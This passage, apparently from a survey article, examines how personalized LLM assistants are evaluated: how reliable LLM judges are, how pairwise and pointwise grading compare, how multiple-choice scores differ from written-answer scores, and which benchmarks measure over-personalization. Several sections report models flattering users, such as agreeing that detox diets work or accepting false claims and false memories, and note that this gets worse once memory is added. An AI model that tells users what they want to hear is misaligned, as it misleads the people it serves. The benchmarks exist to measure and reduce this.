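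The human graders may not be an independent check either. RealPref's graders were graduate students who had contributed to the project, and they practised with the judge's rubric before scoring. Two of them scored the same 20 replies, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.77. In iPrefBench, two people each graded a different half of the sample, so their agreement can't be measured.

These studies show that a judge can apply written instructions to typical replies much as people do. They don't show that it can handle rare or subtle faults, because a random sample contains few of them. They also don't show that users prefer the replies that score well under those instructions. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), an LLM judge picked the reply that the user preferred only about 60% of the time.

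### Judges tested on planted errors

*PERSEVALBENCH* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, October 2026) tested judges on subtle faults planted in replies. Each of its 403 scenarios has a conversation of about 27 turns, which covers two or three tasks and ends with a request, and two replies to that request. One reply uses the user's information correctly, and the other contains a single planted error. The replies are meant to be equally accurate, complete and specific, so that they differ only in how they use the user's information.

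The errors fall into three types. In under-personalization, the reply ignores information it should use. For example, a mother who has stressed her daughter's severe peanut allergy asks whether the girl could use a gym's nutrition station, and the reply calls it a solid option for kids. In over-personalization, the reply uses information that doesn't apply. One user refuses to see tribute bands, and a reply about an anniversary dinner compares the choice of restaurant to that rule. The third type combines both errors by prioritizing the wrong information. For example, a user who once insisted on an online-only degree later accepts a hybrid one, but the reply still excludes everything that isn't online.

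The judge sees the conversation and one reply, without being told which of the user's remarks matter. It then decides whether the reply uses the information correctly, uses too little or uses too much. Liu and colleagues report two rates:

- The **error recognition rate** is the share of faulty replies for which the judge names the right kind of fault. Either error verdict counts for the mixed family.
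- The **false-alarm rate** is the share of correct replies that the judge calls faulty.

Neither rate means much on its own. A judge that always answered "too much" would recognise 67.7% of the errors, more than any judge with published results, but it would also reject every correct reply.

Two graduate students who had not helped build the benchmark judged the replies to 100 of the scenarios under the same conditions. These are the results on that subset, with the number of replies in brackets:

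| Judge | Under-personalization (36) | Over-personalization (40) | Mixed (24) | False alarms (100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human average | 94.4% | 56.3% | 81.3% | 5.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.9% | 70.0% | 70.8% | 26.0% |
| GLM-5 | 58.3% | 60.0% | 54.2% | 9.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 58.3% | 52.5% | 54.2% | 11.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 25.0% | 32.5% | 29.2% | 1.0% |

The gap is clearest in under-personalization, where each person recognised 34 of the 36 errors and Kimi K2.5 recognised 23. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few items. But Kimi K2.5 may not be the best judge in the study. Liu and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.6, but left its individual scores out of the public version because of release restrictions. All five judges are also older than the strongest models now available.

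Judges often noticed that something was wrong but named the opposite fault. Across the full benchmark, the five judges gave 650 verdicts on under-personalized replies and called the reply over-personalized in 173 of them (26.6%). Some of these replies also contained an unplanned over-personalization error. Excluding every reply in which either annotator found such an error lowers the figure to 21.1%. Liu and colleagues read the explanations behind all 173 verdicts. In each, the judge cited something from the conversation but misjudged whether it applied or how much weight it deserved.

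This confusion doesn't affect a pass/fail score, because the reply fails either way, so the judges would do better on a test like PrefEval than their recognition rates suggest. It matters when developers use the verdicts to fix an assistant. If the assistant ignored a user's allergy but the judge reports over-personalization, the developers may make the assistant use its memory less.

On over-personalization, the two human annotators scored 62.5% and 50.0%, both below Kimi K2.5. Part of Kimi's advantage probably comes from rejecting replies too readily, since it also rejected about a quarter of the correct ones. The errors may also be debatable. Many people would find the comparison with tribute bands odd but harmless, especially if the restaurant was a good choice. Claude Sonnet 4.6 planned the scenarios and wrote the replies, so the labels partly reflect what one model treats as excessive.

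Faulty labels explain few of the judges' mistakes. To check the labels, Liu and colleagues had their two annotators decide, without seeing the benchmark's answer, whether each piece of information should determine the reply, guide it or have no effect. After settling their differences, the annotators agreed with the benchmark on 86.3% of these decisions. When a judge's verdict conflicted with the benchmark's, both annotators had agreed with the benchmark in 72.8% of cases and both had disagreed with it in only 7.8%.

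Trouble finding the relevant remarks doesn't explain them either, since highlighting those remarks in the conversation raised the four published recognition rates by only 1.5 to 4 points. Asking the judge to list the evidence first made it recognise more errors but generally also raise more false alarms. Asking for a structured table of the user's information had roughly the opposite effect. Both prompts seem to have changed how willing the judge was to find fault, rather than how well it could tell good replies from bad.

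Judges need to see the user's remarks that are relevant to the reply they are grading. In a test on 50 scenarios, deleting those remarks raised the average false-alarm rate from 12.4% to 67.6%, while deleting the same number of unrelated turns barely changed it. If the judge can't see that a user mentioned an allergy, a reply that allows for it looks as if the assistant made the allergy up. A benchmark that shows its judge only excerpts from a long history risks the same mistake.

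The high agreement in PrefEval and iPrefBench doesn't contradict this, because there the judge is told what the reply should respect. Checking a reply against a known preference is much easier than working out from a conversation which preferences apply and how strongly.

### Two replies side by side

In pairwise comparison, a judge sees two replies and picks the better one. When Liu and colleagues used this method, the judges picked the correct reply over the faulty one 89.0% of the time. When the judges scored each reply separately from 1 to 5, the correct one got the higher score in only 63.0% of pairs.

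Most of the difference between scoring the replies separately and judging them together comes from ties. The two replies got the same score in 35.9% of pairs, since a judge using a five-point scale can easily give two different replies a 4. The faulty reply scored higher in only about 1% of pairs. If a coin toss broke the ties, separate scoring would be right about 81% of the time, and judging the replies together would add roughly 8 percentage points rather than 26.

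The remaining advantage probably comes from comparing the two replies. If one recommends the gym's nutrition station and the other is similar but warns about nuts, the difference draws the judge's attention to the allergy. A judge that sees only the recommendation has to notice the missing warning without that help.

When an assistant is in use, it writes one reply, and developers have no copy of that reply with the error corrected to compare it against. They could compare it with another assistant's reply, but that would only show which of the two was better. One would still win even if both recommended Preservation Hall to the traveller who hates jazz.

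Real replies also differ in length, tone and layout, which can distract the judge. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues gave replies features that judges like but that don't improve quality. This reversed about 35% of pairwise choices but changed only 9% of separate scores. In *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), pairwise judging was much more reliable than rubric scores, but the bias from the order of the replies was 1.23 times as large as the typical difference the test was meant to detect. Testers can cancel most of this bias by running each comparison in both orders, as Liu and colleagues did. Their judges chose the same reply both times in 90.5% of pairs.

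Pairwise judging can still work on less tidy material. In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026), nine graduate students made 419 judgments comparing pairs of replies from two small models, each time choosing the more personalized and useful reply. The judge agreed with the majority choice 90.1% of the time. This supports using a judge to rank two versions of an assistant, but not to measure how often either version is right.

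### How a judge's errors change the score

The effect of a judge's errors on a pass/fail benchmark is easy to calculate. Let *θ* be the true share of good replies, *m* the judge's miss rate (the share of bad replies that it passes) and *f* its false-alarm rate (the share of good replies that it fails). On average, the reported score will be

score = *θ*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *θ*)*m*.

The first term counts the good replies that pass, and the second counts the bad replies that pass by mistake. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work through a judge with a miss rate of 30% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. This is what it would report:

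| True share of good replies | Reported score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30% |
| 10% | 36% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 75% | 75% |
| 90% | 84% |

The judge scores weak assistants too high, because it mistakenly passes some of their many bad replies, and it scores strong ones too low. The two kinds of error cancel out when the true share of good replies is *θ* = *m*/(*m* + *f*), here 75%, where *m* is the share of bad replies the judge passes and *f* is the share of good replies it fails. The judge also shrinks the differences between assistants, so a true gap of 80 points, between 10% and 90%, becomes 48.

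Low scores are particularly sensitive to grading errors. If PrefEval's judge passed 5% of bad replies and failed 5% of good ones, a reported score of 10% would mean a true score of about 6%. The actual share of bad replies passed could well be lower, since a judge that passed 5% of them would have passed more than 1.4% of the replies in Chen and Paracha's test without any history.

The choice of judge can matter more than the choice of assistant. On the full PersEvalBench, Kimi K2.5 recognised 66.5% of errors with a false-alarm rate of 24.6%, while Qwen3-32B recognised 32.0% with a false-alarm rate of 2.5%. If each judge passed every faulty reply it failed to recognise, an assistant whose replies were good half the time would score 54% with Kimi and 83% with Qwen. These scores are upper limits, because a judge that mistook one error for its opposite would still fail the reply.

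If the error rates are known, rearranging the formula recovers the true score:

*θ* = (score − *m*) / (1 − *m* − *f*).

For a reported score of 60% in the example above, this gives (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60, or 50%. To estimate the error rates, people have to grade a sample of replies that the judge has also graded. Lee and colleagues calculate that with this judge and a reported score of 30%, about 200 such replies would narrow the uncertainty to a range of 10 points, even if the benchmark were extremely large. Validation studies commonly use samples of 100 or 200, but these studies usually report only overall agreement, which doesn't separate misses from false alarms.

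*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction becomes unstable when the judge barely separates good replies from bad ones, because the correction then divides by a number close to zero. With the rates assumed for Qwen3-32B, that number would be about 0.3, so an error of one point in the reported score would become more than three points in the corrected one.

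Comparing assistants by their uncorrected scores also assumes that the judge passes the same share of bad replies, and fails the same share of good ones, for every assistant. If so, and if the two shares add up to less than 100%, the better assistant should still score higher, though by less than the true difference. But suppose assistant A gives good replies 60% of the time and assistant B 50%, and B mentions the user's details in every reply. A judge that favors such mentions might pass 40% of B's bad replies and only 10% of A's. If it also fails 10% of good replies from both, A scores 58% and B scores 65%. To detect such a reversal, people would have to grade a separate sample of replies from each assistant.

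## Do the two ways of scoring agree?

If multiple-choice scores reliably predicted an assistant's scores on written answers, testers could do without a judge and its errors. Zhao and colleagues think the prediction is good enough to make multiple choice a cheaper substitute. They found a correlation of 0.73 between PrefEval's multiple-choice and written scores, where 1 would mean that the two always rise and fall together. Jiang and colleagues also report a strong correlation on PersonaMem-v2, but they give no figure and tested only six models, all from OpenAI. With six models, even a measured correlation of 0.9 would be compatible with a true value from about 0.3 to 0.99.

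PrefEval's figure is based on far more data, with up to 360 points from six models, five methods and 12 conversation lengths. Each point is one model using one method, such as a reminder or retrieval, at one length. But short conversations and reminders help a model in both formats, which could produce a strong correlation even if the formats ranked the models differently at any given length. A correlation of 0.73 also leaves nearly half of the variation in one score unexplained by the other.

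### Similar rankings, different levels

A correlation doesn't measure how high the scores are, and in PrefEval the multiple-choice scores are much higher than the scores for written replies. After about 3,000 tokens of unrelated chat, and with no help, the six models chose the right option between 42% and 74% of the time. When they wrote their own replies about the same explicit preferences, their average scores ranged from 9.7% to 17.4%. Lucky guesses explain only part of the gap, since the multiple-choice scores are still 23% to 65% after correcting for guessing.

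The options probably explain much of the rest. All three wrong options in a PrefEval item conflict with the user's preference, as in the New Orleans example, so the list may work much like the one-sentence reminder. Claude 3 Sonnet's scores after ten unrelated turns fit this explanation:

| Method | Choosing | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 74% | 13% |
| Reminder | 96% | 99% |
| Self-critique | 77% | 93% |
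| Worked examples | 90% | 79% |
| Retrieval | 97% | 92% |

With a reminder, the model wrote good replies about as often as it chose them. The large gap appears only in the first row, where the written request gives no hint that a preference matters.

The table also shows that a method can work in one format but not the other. Self-critique appears almost useless for multiple choice but very effective for written answers. In long conversations, it lowered Claude 3 Sonnet's multiple-choice score from 53% to 37% at about 84,000 tokens, but raised its written score from 8% to 22% at about 100,000. Zhao and colleagues noticed that when a model couldn't find the preference, it tended to revise its answer by switching to another option at random.

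Without help, Claude 3 Sonnet chose the correct multiple-choice answer at least 15 points more often than any other model, but the much smaller Mistral 7B followed more preferences in writing (17%, against Sonnet's 13%). Multiple-choice scores can stand in for writing scores in a rough comparison of very different setups, but they are a poor basis for choosing between two models.

On PersonaMem-v2, the two scores are close, at 45.6% on multiple choice and 46.2% on written answers for GPT-5-Chat. All four multiple-choice options are reasonable replies, so they reveal less about the correct answer than PrefEval's options do. The match may still be a coincidence. A model can guess the right option, and a written reply can pass because generic advice happens to suit the user, but these don't necessarily happen equally often.

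Two ways of scoring can rank models in the same order even when they produce different accuracy figures, as a study outside personalization shows. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) asked six models a single day's questions about the news, both with and without answer options, which produced 850 pairs of answers. Accuracy was 86.9% with options and 70% to 71% without, depending on which of three LLM judges graded the answers. The models ranked in the same order in both formats, whichever judge was used.

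### One question in three formats

RealPref adds a third format, true-or-false questions, because Guo and colleagues suspected that models were answering multiple-choice items by comparing the options. In each question, the model sees the request with a single option and judges whether that option would suit the user. Each multiple-choice item becomes two such questions, one with the right option and one with a wrong option, so a model that always says yes scores 50%.

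The team gave seven models histories of about 37,000 tokens in which users gradually revealed their preferences by describing experiences over several sessions. Multiple-choice scores were well above the 25% expected from guessing and differed little between models. True-or-false scores were generally lower, even though guessing would score 50% in that format. The models ranked in a similar order on written answers, but GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini were much further ahead of the rest.

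Part of that lead may come from the grading, since RealPref's awareness scale favours replies that mention the preference.

A test without any history supports the team's suspicion about the options. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 56.3% on multiple choice and 54.6% on true-or-false questions, which become 42% and 9% after correcting for guessing. In one item, a user who finds gym routines monotonous asks for ways to stay active. Three options involve regular classes, a structured programme or a weightlifting schedule, and the fourth is to drop in on local dance events. A model can pick the fourth because it is the odd one out, without knowing anything about the user.

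Guo and colleagues call this unavoidable for dislikes, because every wrong option has to contain the disliked thing. The New Orleans item has the same weakness. A tester could reduce it by making each wrong option violate a different preference, but the history would then have to contain several preferences relevant to one request.

People chose the correct answer 96% to 98% of the time when they saw only the conversations that revealed the preference, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did about as well. So unclear questions are seldom the reason a model fails when it has the full history.

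Guo and colleagues also suggest comparing results from the two formats to find out what went wrong. If a model does badly at both choosing and writing, it probably failed to find or recognise the preference. If it chooses well but its written replies don't reflect the preference, it probably uses what it knows only when something prompts it to. This reasoning works only if a model needs knowledge of the user to score well on multiple choice, so the true-or-false score is a safer starting point.

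### When the preference is in doubt

In PrefEval and RealPref, a good reply always follows the preference. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (Dey, Das and colleagues, 2026) compared the formats on a harder problem, in which the assistant must decide whether to act on the preference at all. Its benchmark scores about 25,000 turns in five languages, from 250 simulated users who each talk to an assistant over 10 to 14 sessions.

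At each turn, the relevant preference is established if the user has stated it and nothing contradicts it, uncertain if the evidence is partial or ambiguous, or revised if newer evidence has overturned it. For example, one simulated user usually books three-star hotels. While planning a reunion, she says they might spend more this time but haven't decided, which makes the preference uncertain. Her preference then changes to four-star hotels and counts as revised until she states it. During that time, a plan priced for three-star hotels is out of date.

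To find out what people want from an assistant in each state, the team showed them 500 dialogues with replies that used different strategies. Three people chose a reply for each dialogue. Their choices were as follows:

| Strategy | Established | Uncertain | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the known preference | 90.4% | 8.5% | 6.2% |
| Ask an open question | 2.4% | 27.0% | 20.0% |
| Check whether the preference still holds | 2.0% | 28.4% | 24.6% |
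| Offer options without committing | 4.0% | 26.6% | 23.0% |
| Acknowledge the change and update | 1.2% | 9.5% | 26.2% |

People clearly wanted the assistant to act on an established preference and not on a doubtful one, but they had no clear favourite among the more cautious strategies. Dey and colleagues therefore accept any of the middle three strategies when a preference is uncertain. When it has been revised, they accept any strategy except acting on the old preference. However, people were judging invented users' conversations, and they might be less patient with questions when they wanted an answer themselves.

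For the multiple-choice test, each turn comes with four replies, two that use an acceptable strategy and two that don't, so guessing would score 50%. People scored 92%. For the written test, three LLM judges identify the main strategy in the model's reply. These are the averages for eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7:

| | Established | Uncertain | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing | 90.3% | 82.4% | 83.5% |
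| Choosing, corrected for guessing | 81% | 65% | 67% |
| Writing | 83.1% | 36.9% | 47.9% |
| Written replies that mainly act on the known preference | 83% | 59% | 52% |

The last row shows that models usually acted on the preference they knew about, whatever its state, which explains most of the pattern. This was the most common main strategy for every model in every state, except that Claude Opus 4.7 asked an open question slightly more often when the preference had been revised. Models became more cautious when a preference was in doubt, but not nearly enough. A high written score for established preferences is therefore weak evidence of good judgement, since a model that always acted on what it remembered would score 100% there and zero in the other two states.

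### How much of the gap is real?

Correcting the choice scores for guessing removes the gap between choosing and writing for established preferences. The correction narrows the gap from 45 points to 28 for uncertain preferences and from 36 to 19 for revised ones.

Written answers have no comparable baseline to subtract. A program that picked one of the five strategies at random would score 20% for established preferences, 60% for uncertain ones and 80% for revised ones, because the number of acceptable strategies differs. The models scored well below these rates for uncertain and revised preferences, so their mistakes come from a consistent habit rather than random choice.

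The written scores also depend on how the judges treat mixed replies. A reply might recommend a three-star hotel and then ask whether the user would like something better. Dey and colleagues score only the main strategy in each reply, but they also report scores that give credit if any element is acceptable. These average about 48% for uncertain preferences and 55% for revised ones, leaving gaps of about 17 and 12 points from the corrected choices. They consider this lenient scoring an upper bound because it rewards a model for adding a question to every reply.

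The choices may also be easier than the judgements a model has to make while writing its own reply, when it has no clear contrast between good and bad replies to guide it. The team told the model that wrote the bad replies to make the faulty strategy obvious from the first sentence. They also kept a turn only if another model ranked both good replies above both bad ones, and rewrote the replies up to six times to meet this condition.

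The models could write better replies than they did. When Dey and colleagues told them which strategy to use, they carried it out on 95% of turns, with little difference between established, uncertain and revised preferences. But telling them only which of these states each preference was in changed their written scores by less than one point. The models apparently needed more help deciding what to do about a doubtful preference than noticing that it was doubtful.

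Measurements inside four smaller models support this. A simple classifier could identify the state of the preference from their internal activity 80.5% of the time, compared with a third of the time by guessing. Ordinary training with rewards for good replies raised these models' average written score from 48.0% to 55.5%. The score reached 65.5% when the team also rewarded them for internally favouring the strategies that people preferred in each state.

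The two formats rank the eight models almost identically. When scores are averaged over the three states, only two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B, switch places. But the scores are much lower for writing (40% to 73%) than for choosing (78% to 92%). Someone who saw only the multiple-choice scores could identify the best model but wouldn't know that even that model often writes the wrong kind of reply.

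Two ways of grading the same written replies can also disagree. For uncertain preferences, GPT-5.4 used an acceptable strategy 62% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 did so 45% of the time. But a model playing the user accepted 52% of GPT-5.4's replies and 66% of Claude's. Whether multiple-choice scores agree with open-ended scores can therefore depend on how the open-ended replies are graded.

### Newer models and an exception

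The gap persists in models from the second half of 2026. *PairPref* tests eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on pairs of situations. Both situations in a pair have the same request and the same valid preference, but the preference should guide the reply in only one. Models chose suitable replies for both situations in 23.6% to 66.4% of pairs, compared with 12.5% for guessing. When they wrote their own replies, both were suitable in only 3.6% to 18.3% of pairs.

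According to the paper, these rates aren't directly comparable, partly because the written results leave out replies that hedge between two recommendations. Comparing each model's choices with its own written replies is more informative. Even on pairs where a model had chosen correctly both times, it used the preference in both written replies 72% to 92% of the time.

In one case, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee has just enough credit left for coffee from the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 chose the reply that suggested the urn coffee, but when it wrote its own reply, it told the user to skip the urn and get coffee at another shop later.

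Models can also do better when writing a reply than when choosing an answer. In *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026), models decide whether a preference should be ignored, support the reply or dominate it. A model that wrongly picks "support" for a preference that should dominate can still write a reply that respects it, so it loses a point for the choice but not for the reply. This doesn't help when the preference should be ignored, and models found ignoring a preference much harder than following one.

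### Training on one format

If choosing an answer and writing one used exactly the same ability, training a model on either should improve both. Jiang and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-4B, a small open model. They trained their main version on 80% multiple-choice and 20% written-answer questions from PersonaMem-v2, and it scored 53.8% on multiple choice and 56.0% on written answers. They then trained two more versions on the same number of examples, one using only multiple-choice questions and the other only written-answer questions.

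Compared with the model trained on the mixture, the model trained only on multiple choice scored 13.1 points lower on written answers, which would put it at about 43%. The model trained only on written answers scored 18.2 points lower than the mixture-trained model on multiple choice. It also scored 3.7 points lower on written answers, even though it had trained on that format.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that written questions teach conversational skill but give a less stable reward than an exact answer key. The 3.7-point loss fits this explanation, but it is small and another training run might not reproduce it. The GPT-5-Chat judges that graded the final test also provided the rewards for written answers in training. The model trained only on written questions scored lower even though it had the most training on those judges' scores.

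Some of the larger losses may reflect unfamiliarity with a format rather than a poorer understanding of users. A model trained only to write replies may be worse at comparing four options, however much it knows about the person. But this would also weaken the case for using one score to predict the other. The correlations on PrefEval and PersonaMem-v2 come mostly from models that were not trained for those tests, and they may not hold for models trained on one format. For example, the system in *Learning What to Share and What to Personalize* was trained on PersonaMem items before it was tested on PersonaMem's multiple-choice questions, so its score there can't show how well it would write a reply to the same users.

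## When should a remembered preference be left out of the answer?

Nearly every item in PrefEval and PersonaMem requires the assistant to use something the user has said, so an assistant that used what it remembered in every reply could score well on both. It would leave jazz out of a New Orleans weekend plan for a user who dislikes it, but it might also bring up jazz when the same user wanted help with a tax form. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* compares four earlier benchmarks, including PrefEval and LongMemEval, and concludes that all four are built on the assumption that a stored preference should determine the answer.

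Over-personalization means using true information about the user where it is irrelevant, repetitive, outdated or unwelcome. It takes several forms:

- Irrelevant use. In an item from Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *OP-Bench*, a user who often talks about cooking asks how HTTP differs from HTTPS. A reply that explains web protocols through recipes would fail.
- Repetitive use. A keen hiker gets a hiking suggestion for the weekend, then for a birthday, then for a present for their mother.
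- Outdated use. A user planned a cruise in spring, and the assistant is still steering the conversation towards cruises in autumn.
- Socially unsuitable use. In an example from *PersonaMem-v3*, a user wants a hotel, and the reply mentions their earlier interest in cosmetic surgery on the face.
- Flattering use. A user who has praised detox diets asks whether they work, and the assistant says yes because it knows which answer the user would like.

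### Choosing to ignore a preference

RPEval, the benchmark in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, has models choose between ignoring a stored preference, using it to support the answer alongside general suggestions, and letting it dominate the answer. In one example, a user who wants audio to help them sleep has a stored preference for music with a strong rhythm. A similarity search will find that preference because both texts are about music, but the assistant should ignore it.

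GPT-4.1 wrote everyday requests and then, for each one, preferences to fit each of the three labels. This produced 8,255 items. People checked over 1,000 of them, agreed on 91.9% at first, and settled on a test set of 953. These are the results when the model had one preference to consider, where guessing would get 33%:

| | Ignore | Support | Dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86% | 100% | 98% |
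| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% | 78% | 82% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28% | 34% | 96% |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 58% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6% | 84% | 24% |

Every model's prompt included an instruction to consider whether the preference applied, yet GPT-5 and Qwen2.5-7B did much worse than guessing when the right choice was to ignore it. With three to eight irrelevant preferences in the input, people ignored all of them 75% of the time. The best model did so 12% of the time, and GPT-5 never did.

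The paper reports that more capable models are worse at ignoring preferences. The three larger models fit that pattern, but Qwen2.5-7B, by far the smallest, did worst. Four models are too few to establish a trend, and all four are now old.

In written replies, too, models seldom left out a preference they should have used. More often, they limited their suggestions to things that matched a preference, or added suggestions based on it that the user had no use for.

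The paper's remedy is to have the model imagine how the user would have worded the request if they had wanted the preference to count. For example, someone who wanted a strong rhythm at bedtime would probably have said so. On failures collected from a commercial assistant, the model handled every preference correctly in 73% of cases with this method, compared with 48% with a plain prompt. A prompt that only told the model to check whether each preference applied scored 13%, perhaps because it drew attention to the preferences.

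### What happens when an assistant gains a memory

Hu and colleagues compared the same models with and without memory. They took long conversations from LoCoMo, treated one speaker in each as the user, and wrote 1,700 test items for 20 users. Some questions are unrelated to the user's interests, and others only seem related. A third group tests for flattery by inviting the assistant to accept a false claim, take the user's side in a moral dispute, or confirm a memory that doesn't exist. An LLM judge scores these replies.

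More than half of the items test repetition. The assistant answers several different questions about one of the user's interests, and a program measures how similar pairs of replies are in meaning. The score is 1 minus the average similarity.

These are the results for GPT-4o-mini, where higher scores mean less over-personalization. The last row gives the systems' scores for recall on LoCoMo itself.

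| | No memory | Plain retrieval | Mem0 | MemOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated questions | 99.9 | 77.6 | 48.2 | 42.7 |
| Questions that only seem related | 99.6 | 59.0 | 46.2 | 36.6 |
| Variety of replies | 71.9 | 63.3 | 56.0 | 54.7 |
| Resisting false facts | 81.0 | 38.6 | 44.4 | 39.2 |
| Not automatically taking the user's side | 83.4 | 43.4 | 51.0 | 44.4 |
| Rejecting false memories | 68.5 | 26.8 | 22.2 | 23.4 |
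| Recall | n/a | 48.7 | 6.1 | 77.9 |

Adding memory lowered the overall score by 26.2% to 61.1% across all the models and memory systems. The effect on flattery is striking because knowing a user's interests doesn't make a false claim true. Mem0 recalled almost nothing and still brought up the user's details where they didn't belong, so good memory alone doesn't explain over-personalization. However, a recall score as low as 6.1 may point to a fault in the setup.

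The variety score is the weakest of these measures because it doesn't account for what the replies have in common. Dinner suggestions for a user with a gluten allergy should resemble one another, but this score would penalize that similarity.

Part of the problem lies in retrieval. The memory systems supplied passages even when the question had nothing to do with the user, and the models then gave the average word of those passages more than twice as much attention as the average word of the question. (Attention here is a quantity inside the model that affects how much each piece of text contributes to the next word. A high value doesn't prove that the passage caused the mistake.)

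Hu and colleagues also tried filtering or condensing the retrieved passages before the model answered. The most effective methods improved scores by up to 20%, but often reduced recall, by up to 8.5%. No method substantially reduced over-personalization without affecting recall.

Taken alone, OP-Bench has the opposite weakness to PrefEval, because an assistant that remembers nothing gets the best score. The paper treats that score as the upper limit and therefore also reports recall on LoCoMo. But OP-Bench and LoCoMo use different questions, so a model could do well on both by learning which kinds of question call for memory, without judging whether a particular preference suits a particular request.

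### Writing to someone else

Each task in *BenchPreS* mixes preferences that the assistant should apply with preferences that it should leave out. The assistant writes a message on the user's behalf to a person or institution, such as a court clerk, a bank or a tax official. The benchmark has 39 of these tasks and ten simulated users. Each user's memory holds about 152 details, five of them preferences about style, such as a humorous tone, emojis, bold text or a nickname. On average, 1.7 of the five suit a given message.

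An LLM judge decides which preferences appear in the message. The benchmark then reports the share of suitable preferences that the model applied and the share of unsuitable ones. A model that applied everything would score 100% on both, and one that applied nothing would score 0% on both. These are the results for the four strongest models, with the last column showing the effect of an instruction to use only preferences that suit the task:

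| Model | Suitable preferences applied | Unsuitable preferences applied | Unsuitable, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.7% | 86.5% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 87.6% | 61.2% | 40.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.9% | 53.0% | 14.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.3% | 41.0% | 21.5% |

It is easy to recognise when a model has used a remembered preference where it shouldn't have. One model described a user's rental history to a tenant-screening company as "about as empty as a salad bar at a donut convention". Another signed a letter to an insurance agent "Rambo" because the user liked the assistant to call them that.

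The paper argues that models don't select preferences by context and only vary in how strongly they apply all of them. The table doesn't support this very well, because the four models applied nearly the same share of suitable preferences but differed by up to 45 points in how often they applied unsuitable ones. Some were therefore much better at telling the two apart. A test that counted only suitable preferences would have rated them about equal.

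The instruction moved Gemini 3 Pro from the worst of the four to the best, and the model still applied 84.9% of the suitable preferences. Evidently it could already detect that jokes don't belong in a loan application, but it didn't leave them out without the instruction. PrefEval's one-sentence reminder had a similar effect in the opposite direction, leading models to use preferences they had been leaving out.

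### The same request in two situations

In *BenchPreS*, a model can score fairly well by learning that jokes and emojis don't belong in official letters. *PairPref* prevents this shortcut by testing a preference twice with the same request and changing only the situation. Its 1,227 pairs cover 45 preferences, and the situations differ in things like who else is present, how much time there is and what the user can afford.

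In one pair, a user who enjoys only very spicy food is at a noodle restaurant and asks "What should I order?" In the first situation the user is eating alone. In the second, someone who has been hiccuping since trying the table sauce is sharing the bowl. The model chooses from the same four replies each time:

- a Sichuan hot pot with extra chillies at the highest heat
- a lighter hot pot at medium heat, with the chilli oil kept separate
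- a mild beef noodle soup
- advice about whether a pizza restaurant is still delivering

The first reply is right when the user eats alone. The second or third is right when the user is sharing. The main measure is

selectivity = use of the preference where it fits − use of the preference where it doesn't.

A model that always follows the preference scores 100 − 100 = 0, one that never does scores 0 − 0 = 0, and one that tosses a coin averages 50 − 50 = 0. Only a model that responds to the difference between the situations can score above zero. Ordinary accuracy would not show this, since a model that always chose the hottest dish would be right in half of the situations, even though it would get no pair fully right.

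Keeping the request fixed also means that its topic can't show whether to apply the preference. When the team gave a model only the preference and the request, it decided to apply the preference in 99.4% of pairs. A preference about spicy food is relevant to ordering dinner no matter who is sharing the dish, so a memory module that selects preferences by topic would supply it in both situations and leave the decision to the model.

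| Model | Used where it fits | Used where it doesn't | Selectivity, choosing | Selectivity, writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.4% | 11.5% | 64.9 | 1.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.2% | 14.7% | 56.6 | 10.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.9% | 22.9% | 56.0 | 14.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 75.1% | 57.4% | 17.7 | 2.8 |

Grok 4.6 would rank above GPT-6 Astra if the benchmark contained only situations where the preference fits, but Grok often follows the preference even when it doesn't fit. Claude Opus 5 lost nearly all of its selectivity when it wrote its own replies, and the other models lost most of theirs. In the scores for written replies, a reply that relies on the preference only implicitly gets half credit.

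The paired measure also helps to interpret the effect of a prompt. An instruction that a preference can be true without being applicable made Claude Opus 5 less likely to use preferences, without making it better at deciding when to use them. Its misuse fell from 11.5% to 3.6%, but its use of preferences where they did fit also fell, from 76.4% to 67.6%, so its selectivity went from 64.9 to 64.0. The same instruction raised Grok 4.6's selectivity from 17.7 to about 31.

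Some of the selectivity in the multiple-choice results doesn't depend on memory. When the team removed all the memories, five models still scored between 28 and 37. For example, if a user can afford only the coffee from the self-serve urn, a model can reject the expensive coffee without knowing the user's tastes.

The evidence for the answer key is good but incomplete. Two people judged 200 pairs and agreed on 99% of decisions about whether the preference applied. Both confirmed the key in 90% of pairs. However, the team had rewritten one or both situations in 107 of the 200 pairs before the two people saw them, while the models answered the original versions. The human judgments matched the key in all 93 unchanged pairs. Nobody checked the LLM judge's verdicts on the written replies against human ones, and LLM judges often confuse too little personalization with too much.

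### Restraint in PersonaMem-v3

*PersonaMem-v3*, which researchers at Meta and two universities released in August 2026, tests whether an assistant knows when to leave out what it remembers about a user, as well as when to use it. Each of its 200 users is a blend of several people's real social media records, with around 4,000 recorded actions over 30 days. GPT-5.5 turned these into histories across six simulated apps: Instagram, Facebook, Threads, a chatbot, a service for chatting with AI characters, and a calendar.

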